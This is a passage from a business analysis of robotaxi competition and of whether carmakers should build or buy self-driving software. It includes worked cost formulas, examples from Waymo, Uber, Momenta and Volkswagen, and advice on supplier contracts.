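San Francisco is the best-documented case. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, found that a Waymo ride there averaged $20.43 in the spring of 2025, 31 percent more than an Uber. At the turn of the year it averaged $19.69, 13 percent more. The gap narrowed mostly because Uber's prices rose. Waymo had cut its price by less than a dollar, even though Tesla was charging only $8.17 on average. Tesla had few cars, and they had a human in the driver's seat, so Waymo had little reason to respond. Zoox has also carried passengers in the city, but on free demonstration rides that hardly count as price competition.

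Guangzhou has two large driverless services. WeRide covers all of the Tianhe and Haizhu districts, and Pony.ai's connected service area of more than 1,000 square kilometres includes much of the city centre. Huxiu (虎嗅网) says that Chinese operators' busiest areas overlap. Both companies say their cars in Guangzhou cover their own costs. If that is true, competition has not driven fares below the level needed to cover those costs.

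Robotaxi fares can be low even when robotaxi companies barely compete with each other. In 2024, Baidu's Apollo Go charged 4 to 16 yuan for trips in Wuhan that cost 18 to 30 yuan with a human driver, although it had little driverless competition there. Baidu was using discounts to win passengers from ordinary taxis.

Human drivers still set the going rate almost everywhere, because they give nearly all the rides. A robotaxi owner can charge about as much and keep what would have been the driver's pay. A second robotaxi company can do the same without lowering the price. Fares will show whether the companies' driving is interchangeable only when there are enough robotaxis to compete mainly with one another, and no city has clearly reached that point.

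### Which layer can the others replace?

The cars look easy to replace. Waymo has used Jaguars and is adding Hyundais and Zeekr's Ojai. Pony.ai's newest robotaxi comes in versions from Toyota, BAIC and GAC, all of which carry passengers without a driver. Carmakers are competing for these orders, and none can stop a robotaxi service by refusing to sell to it. Cleaning and charging make up a large part of the cost of a ride, but Moove and others will do this work for a fee, and it requires only some land, electricity and staff in each city.

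Few companies in the United States yet have driving software that regulators allow on the road without a driver. Waymo has thousands of cars, and no American rival has reported anything close to that scale. Rubenfeld warned in 2025 that most of Uber's partners might not survive, because they lacked both Waymo's technology and a parent as rich as Alphabet. Two of them have so far done better than that warning suggested. Motional's launch had slipped and Avride had seemed far from carrying passengers, but both were giving rides through Uber by August 2026. Uber has also set up a division, AV Labs, to collect driving data with its own sensor-equipped cars and share what it learns with its partners. Rubenfeld thinks Uber needs only a few of them to survive.

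In China the same layer is much less scarce. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide all run large fleets, and 虎嗅网 argues that Pony.ai can't keep city permits, busy areas, carmakers' factories or investors' money to itself. US rules keep Chinese driving software out, so an American operator can't benefit from that competition, though a European or Gulf city can. Uber already works with all three companies, so if one asks for too much, Uber can turn to another.

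The demand network is scarce only in some places. Waymo's Californian customers book about 357,000 rides a week through Waymo's own app, so plenty of people will install a new app for a service that they like and can count on. In a city where Waymo has 50 cars, customers would often wait too long. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says its 20 biggest cities bring in only 30 percent of its American bookings and 25 percent of its profits. A robotaxi company would need a great many cars to serve the thousands of smaller places that make up the rest. A Chinese developer arriving in Zagreb or London needs Uber's customers, and Uber can more easily do without that particular developer.

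For now, the scarcer layer is probably self-driving technology in big American cities and customers almost everywhere else Uber operates. Austin and Atlanta will test this directly in 2028, when Waymo can take bookings itself and Uber can offer cars from Waymo's rivals. If Waymo's cars there stay as busy as they were on Uber, Uber's network was worth less than the commission it charged. If they sit empty while Uber's customers ride in an Avride or a Zoox, Waymo's technology was easier to replace than the company thought.

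## When should a large firm build, buy or do both?

We won't have an answer from Austin and Atlanta before 2028, and many firms have to choose sooner. A carmaker needs about two years to get a supplier's software into a new model, so one planning a car for 2029 will probably have to sign a contract in 2027. A firm that wants to build its own system has to start even earlier.

### Putting numbers on the choice

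To compare building with buying, a firm needs to estimate seven things:

- *C*, the total cost of developing the system
- *p*, the chance of success, meaning that the system ends up at least as good as one the firm could have bought
- *N*, the number of cars a year that will have the system
- *s*, the licence fee saved on each car
- *L*, the number of years the firm will put the system in new cars
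- *m*, the extra profit per car while the firm's system is ahead
- *T*, the number of years the lead lasts

Building pays if

p × N × (s × L + m × T) > C

The term *s × L* is the saving on licence fees, and *m × T* is the extra profit from having a better system than everyone else. Only profit above what the firm would earn with a bought system counts towards *m*. If a carmaker could earn $1,000 per car from subscriptions to a bought system and $1,500 from its own, *m* is $500.

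Suppose a carmaker spends $7.5 billion developing a self-driving system, somewhat less than GM spent on Cruise. If it puts the system in a million cars a year for seven years and saves an $800 licence fee on each, it saves $5.6 billion, which is $1.9 billion less than the development cost. If success is certain and the carmaker's lead lasts two years, it sells two million cars while it is ahead and has to earn an extra $950 on each to break even.

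If the chance of success is only 50 percent, a successful project has to bring in $15 billion to justify the investment. The lead must then bring in $9.4 billion, or $4,700 per car. Tesla charges $99 a month for Full Self-Driving in the United States, so $950 equals about ten months of subscription fees from every buyer, and $4,700 equals nearly four years of fees. The carmaker would have to earn all of this on top of what it could have earned with a bought system.

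If self-driving becomes a commodity, *s*, *m* and *T* fall together. Suppliers competing on price charge lower fees, so a firm saves less by building its own system. Rival carmakers can buy something nearly as good, which lowers *m*, and they can buy it sooner, which shortens *T*. Because *m* and *T* are multiplied, halving both cuts the value of the lead to a quarter. In the example with certain success, halving all three would reduce the total gain from $7.5 billion to less than $3.3 billion. Development would probably get cheaper too as methods spread, but its cost would have to fall by more than half to match the drop in the gain.

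This is the extra profit per car that the same $7.5 billion project would need:

| Licence fee saved | Certain success, two-year lead | 50% chance, two-year lead | 50% chance, one-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $950 | $4,700 | $9,400 |
| $540 | $1,860 | $5,610 | $11,220 |
| $200 | $3,050 | $6,800 | $13,600 |

The middle row uses the rough estimate of what Momenta receives per car in China.

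The formula leaves out several things that can change the answer. It counts a dollar saved in seven years the same as a dollar today. At 8 percent interest, saving $800 million a year for seven years is worth only about $4.2 billion when the first car goes on sale. The formula also leaves out the cost of keeping the software current, which at $300 million a year would subtract another $2.1 billion over the seven years. Licensing the system to other carmakers for a million more cars a year, at $400 each, would add $2.8 billion over the same period.

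It also assumes that the supplier never raises its price. Each $100 increase in the fee would add $700 million to the savings from building, so at $1,100 per car the project would pay for itself without any lead, if it succeeded. Such an increase is more likely if few suppliers are left to compete. Gasgoo's *Momenta Hong Kong IPO* says Huawei and Momenta together held 72.8 percent of Chinese city driver assistance in April 2026, and calls this a duopoly. The August ranking that put DeepRoute second gave the same two firms only about 30 percent. A carmaker that believed the higher figure would have much more reason to worry about future fees.

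Finally, the formula uses the same cost for a failed project as for a successful one, but a well-run firm would stop a failing project earlier. Suppose it could spend $1.5 billion on a first stage to find out whether the system was going to work, and commit the other $6 billion only if it was. With a 50 percent chance of going ahead, the expected cost would drop from $7.5 billion to $4.5 billion, and the extra profit needed per car would drop from $4,700 to $1,700. This reduction comes from a change in management alone, and it depends on the firm being willing to admit after spending $1.5 billion that the project isn't working.

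### Building some of it

Most large carmakers are building some parts of their self-driving systems and buying others. Rivian's Scaringe did not mention this option when he told Stratechery that every carmaker has three choices: develop a system, buy one, or neglect the technology and lose market share.

The cheapest option between building and buying is to keep a small team of experts. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave the standard argument for this in *Absorptive Capacity*. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm's people already know. In one study they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning LISP as their first programming language. Similarly, engineers who have trained a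 driving model are more likely to notice when a supplier's demonstration route avoids left turns across traffic.

Research is worth something even if the firm never sells the result, because the firm learns from it how to judge and use other people's work. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy this ability when it needs it. New technical staff take a long time to become useful in product development because they must learn the company's products, procedures and needs. One brilliant expert isn't enough either, because the colleagues who act on the expert's advice must know enough to understand it.

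A large carmaker can afford its own automated driving team. If each of the 1,200 people working on automated driving at Volkswagen's CARIAD costs €150,000 a year, the total is €180 million, or €20 for each car the group sells. The team would still have plenty of work under the reported deal with Wayve, though WinFuture's *Wayve gegen Nvidia* (2026) says that CARIAD as a whole still plans to cut 1,000 of its more than 4,000 jobs.

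In-house experts can also give bad advice. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a group whose members all think in the same specialised way may reject good ideas from outside, which engineers call the "not invented here" syndrome. Experts whose jobs depend on the choice have a more obvious reason to be biased. Volkswagen's managers seem to have disagreed about this decision. According to WinFuture, Audi's chief executive, Gernot Döllner, who leads the Volkswagen group's technology steering committee, preferred Nvidia's complete system.

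Using two suppliers preserves bargaining power and limits the hold-up problem that Rivian had with its parts suppliers. But the two suppliers may not be fully independent. Mercedes can bargain with both Wayve and Nvidia, but *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Nvidia owns shares in Wayve and that Wayve trained its software for Mercedes on Nvidia's computers. If Nvidia charged more for computing, both systems could become more expensive. Volkswagen has a more independent alternative in Mobileye, which has worked with it on motorway assistance for petrol and diesel cars since 2025, according to *VW and Bosch end Automated Driving Alliance (ADA)* (newmobility.news, 2026).

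Many carmakers also buy a stake in their supplier, as Mercedes, Nissan and Stellantis did with Wayve. Mercedes and BYD's investment arm bought into Momenta's share offering, according to TechNode's *Momenta launches Hong Kong IPO* (2026). *Momenta prepares $1bn Hong Kong IPO at $9bn valuation* (Jha, 2026) lists General Motors, Toyota and SAIC as earlier investors.

A stake in a supplier protects a carmaker better against a price increase for many customers than against one for that carmaker alone. Suppose a carmaker buys software for a million cars a year from a supplier it owns 2 percent of, and investors value the supplier at 20 times its profit. If the supplier charges only this carmaker $200 more per car, the carmaker loses $200 million a year. The supplier's value rises by $4 billion, so the carmaker's stake gains $80 million, which covers less than five months of the increase. If the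 supplier becomes so dominant that it can charge ten such customers $200 more per car, its value rises by $40 billion. The carmaker's stake then gains $800 million, which covers four years of the increase.

In a joint venture, two firms share the cost and both may use the result. If a partner paid half of the $7.5 billion, each firm would spend $3.75 billion and could still save $5.6 billion in fees. The project would then need a 67 percent chance of success to be worthwhile on saved fees alone. The carmaker couldn't expect much of a lead over competitors, because the partner would have the same software and might sell it to them. A joint venture therefore makes more sense for avoiding fees than for making a brand stand out. Having two sets of managers may also lower the chance of success, and Argo and the alliance with Bosch give little reason to assume it would be as high as 67 percent.

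The last middle course is to buy the driving model but own the recordings from the cars, the operating system, and the driver's interface (the screens, controls and warnings). A carmaker that owns these can replace the model without changing what its customers see, and can use old recordings to train or test the new one.

Carmakers are already buying in this way. *The end of the bundle* (2026), by Roland Berger, a consultancy that advises the industry, describes one European carmaker that buys perception software and plain cameras from different firms, and another that wants to do the same with driver-monitoring software. Roland Berger expects suppliers' revenue from software sold together with hardware to fall by 24 percent a year until 2030, while carmakers' in-house development grows by 25 percent a year. A carmaker that buys parts separately also learns what each one costs, which makes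 its next negotiation easier. However, it has to make the parts work together, which is difficult without the expert team.

### What is waiting worth?

A firm may do best to wait until it can tell whether driving software will be cheap. For example, the licence fee might be equally likely to settle at $2,000 per car, because few suppliers survive, or $200, because many do. This example leaves out any lead and assumes that the $7.5 billion project would succeed.

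If the carmaker starts now, it saves either $14 billion or $1.4 billion in fees over seven years. The average is $7.7 billion, so building looks barely worthwhile, with an expected gain of $0.2 billion.

Suppose the firm instead waits two years, pays an expert team $100 million a year in the meantime, and gets only five years' use from the system. If the fee turns out to be $2,000, it spends $7.5 billion to build and saves $10 billion, a gain of $2.5 billion. If the fee is $200, it buys, avoiding the cost of building but gaining nothing. The average gain is $1.25 billion, or $1.05 billion after paying the team. Waiting is worth five times as much as building now, even though the firm gives up two years of savings.

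That calculation assumes the firm can still build after two years. If *q* is the chance that it can, the expected gain from waiting is *q* × $1.25 billion − $0.2 billion. Waiting beats building now only when *q* is above about a third. The carmaker should also build now if starting late would push the cost of development above $9.2 billion.

In the worst case, which Cohen and Levinthal called "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. It no longer knows enough to see which developments matter, so it doesn't notice that it should return. Returning also costs more each year, because new knowledge builds on earlier knowledge. They mention the calculator industry, which a number of firms had to leave when electronic machines replaced electromechanical ones.

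The history of driving software partly contradicts the idea that firms that wait will be locked out. Rivian's CEO, RJ Scaringe, calls everything the industry did before about 2020 or 2021 "largely throwaway", because end-to-end models replaced it. A carmaker that had waited until then would have saved a lot of money and lost little. Rivian started again in 2021 and had a new system in its cars three years later, though it already had engineers and a car in production. Lockout is more likely when new methods build on old ones than when they replace them, and nobody knows which the next change will do.

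Engineers can be hard to recruit, but they become available when other projects close, as Ford found when Argo closed. A carmaker can't go back and collect recordings it never made. If one selling a million cars a year waits two years to fit suitable cameras and secure the rights to their recordings, it will have two million cars on the road that give it no training data. It can safely postpone training its own driving model, but it shouldn't postpone the cameras, the data rights or the expert team. Roland Berger would add the onboard computer to that list, because its capacity limits which models the car can ever run.

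Many carmakers are in effect waiting in this way. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, describes an industry that has given up the all-or-nothing race to higher levels of automation and now sells advanced Level 2 systems. These systems bring in revenue and data and help prepare regulators for higher levels. Carmakers can therefore keep the option of building their own technology while making a profit, or at least losing less money.

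### What should different firms do?

A mass-market carmaker should usually buy a driverless system, and may be right to build its own driver assistance. Say that driver assistance costs $1 billion to develop and $100 million a year to maintain for seven years, has a 70 percent chance of success, and saves a $400 fee. Building then pays if

0.7 × (N × $400 × 7 − $700 million) > $1 billion

which requires about 760,000 equipped cars a year. If a fifth of Ford's roughly four million cars had such a system, Ford would just clear the bar. If competition cut the fee to $300, it would need just over a million and should buy.

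The advice to buy driverless systems depends on there being suitable suppliers. If the other leaders kept their systems to themselves, as Tesla does, or only one supplier could show that its cars were safe, mass-market carmakers should consider building a system together, since none of them would lose much by sharing it.

A premium carmaker sells fewer cars but can charge more for each. If it equips 300,000 cars a year, the $7.5 billion system from the first example would cost $25,000 for each car in a year's production. Seven years of saved fees would cover $5,600 of that. Even if success were certain, the remaining $19,400 would have to come from a two-year lead. That would require $9,700 of extra profit on every car sold in those two years, and few people will pay that much extra for better driving software.

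It makes more sense for such a firm to buy the model and spend its own money on the interface, comfort, and how smoothly the car brakes and turns. If being ahead is worth $950 per car, the firm could also pay up to $285 million for a year in which no other brand gets the supplier's newest version. Mercedes-Benz is relying on partners for driverless cars too. It has one robotaxi plan with Nvidia and Uber, and another with Momenta, in which the mobility company Lumo plans to run the service.

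This advice depends on customers caring more about the Mercedes than about the software. If buyers of expensive cars started asking which company's system was inside, as some buyers in China may be doing with Huawei, a premium carmaker would be less able to justify its high prices. It would then need its own system, or at least a large stake in one.

A ride-hailing company already has the customers, so it should buy self-driving services from as many suppliers as it can, as Uber does. If it built its own system, it would compete with the firms whose cars it needs.

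The emergence of a single dominant robotaxi firm is the development most likely to reverse this conclusion. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), two legal scholars who propose a plan for regulating robotaxis, warn that letting one private company dominate transport risks monopoly abuse, and say regulators can act now to prevent it. If regulators don't, a ride-hailing company could pay to keep a rival supplier in business. Suppose a monopolist could take an extra $2 per ride on a billion rides a year, or $6 billion over three years. Spending $1 billion on a competitor with a one in five chance of preventing this would be worthwhile, because the expected saving is $1.2 billion. If there were plenty of safe suppliers, the ride-hailing company could instead stop financing fleets and let other people own the cars.

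A technology group with cheap capital has the best case for building everything, mostly because it can earn money from rides. If the fare is $15 and running costs are $7.50 per ride, as estimated earlier, a robotaxi giving 18 rides a day earns about $49,000 a year after running costs. That is more than 60 times the $800 licence fee on a private car, and a fleet of 100,000 would earn about $4.9 billion a year.

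Such a group can also wait longer for a return. A payoff of $20 billion in ten years is worth $12.3 billion today to a firm that needs a 5 percent return, but only $6.4 billion to one that needs 12 percent. If development costs $7.5 billion, paid at the start, the project makes sense only for the first firm. That may be why Alphabet kept going when GM did not. Amazon is making a similar investment in Zoox, whose factory in Hayward, California, can produce more than 10,000 robotaxis a year, Verdict reports.

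But the margin on each ride could shrink quickly. If competition took $5 off the fare, the 100,000 cars would contribute $1.6 billion a year. A technology group starting from scratch today would probably enter the market when several rivals are already cutting prices. It should probably build only if it has reason to think driverless software will stay scarce, or if it can buy a struggling developer for much less than the cost of starting from scratch. Otherwise it would do better to sell chips, computing or maps to the competing firms.

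### What has to be in the contract?

For a firm that buys, the contract determines how much it can still change later. Roland Berger distinguishes three ways in which carmakers pay for software:

| What the carmaker pays for | Who owns the software | How much of the supplier's cost the carmaker can see |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | The carmaker | About 99% |
| A defined piece of work | The carmaker | About 90% |
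| A licence | The supplier | Very little |

Suppliers usually license their driving models, because a company that has spent billions on one won't sign over ownership to its first customer. The buyer therefore doesn't own the model and can't easily tell whether the price is fair, so it needs other clauses in the contract to protect it.

Data rights matter most. The raw recordings, and the right to train a competing supplier's model on them, are of little use to the carmaker unless other firms can read their format. The supplier will want the recordings too, and if it may use them to improve the software in rival brands, the carmaker should pay a lower fee.

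The parties also need to agree who controls updates. A supplier would like every customer on the newest version, because maintaining old ones is expensive. A carmaker needs the right to test an update first, refuse it, and return to the previous version if the update causes problems. It also needs a deadline for the supplier to fix dangerous faults. A supplier that has promised to pay for crashes may reasonably decline to pay for one that a rejected update would have prevented, so the contract should say how long the carmaker may delay an update before it becomes responsible for such crashes.

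Liability is harder to assign when the parts come from different firms. If a car brakes for no reason, the fault could lie in the camera, the model, or the software that connects them. Roland Berger points out that suppliers can end up having to warrant combinations of parts they didn't choose. They will either charge for that risk or dispute every claim. A carmaker can reduce these disputes by making one firm, possibly itself, responsible for the whole system and by requiring all the firms to share their logs after a crash.

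The contract's exit clause has to cover both a change of supplier and the supplier's collapse. Momenta has warned investors that it might not make a profit for the foreseeable future, according to The Next Web's *Self-driving firm Momenta opens $752mn Hong Kong IPO*. A carmaker can ask the supplier to leave a copy of the code, the trained model and the training tools with a neutral third party, who releases them if the supplier fails. With the model alone, the cars would keep driving as they do now, but correcting it would require the tools and people who know how to use them. The contract should also fix the price of later updates and let the carmaker leave if a competitor buys the supplier.

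A buyer of a driverless system also needs to see the evidence that it is safe. In January 2026 a United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the American law firm Sidley, explains that the regulation relies on a safety case and sets no single pass mark. A carmaker can't defend a safety case it hasn't read, so it needs the test results, the assumptions behind the simulations, the list of known weaknesses, and notice whenever an update changes any of them. If a supplier refuses to provide these, that is a reason not to buy, however low the fee.
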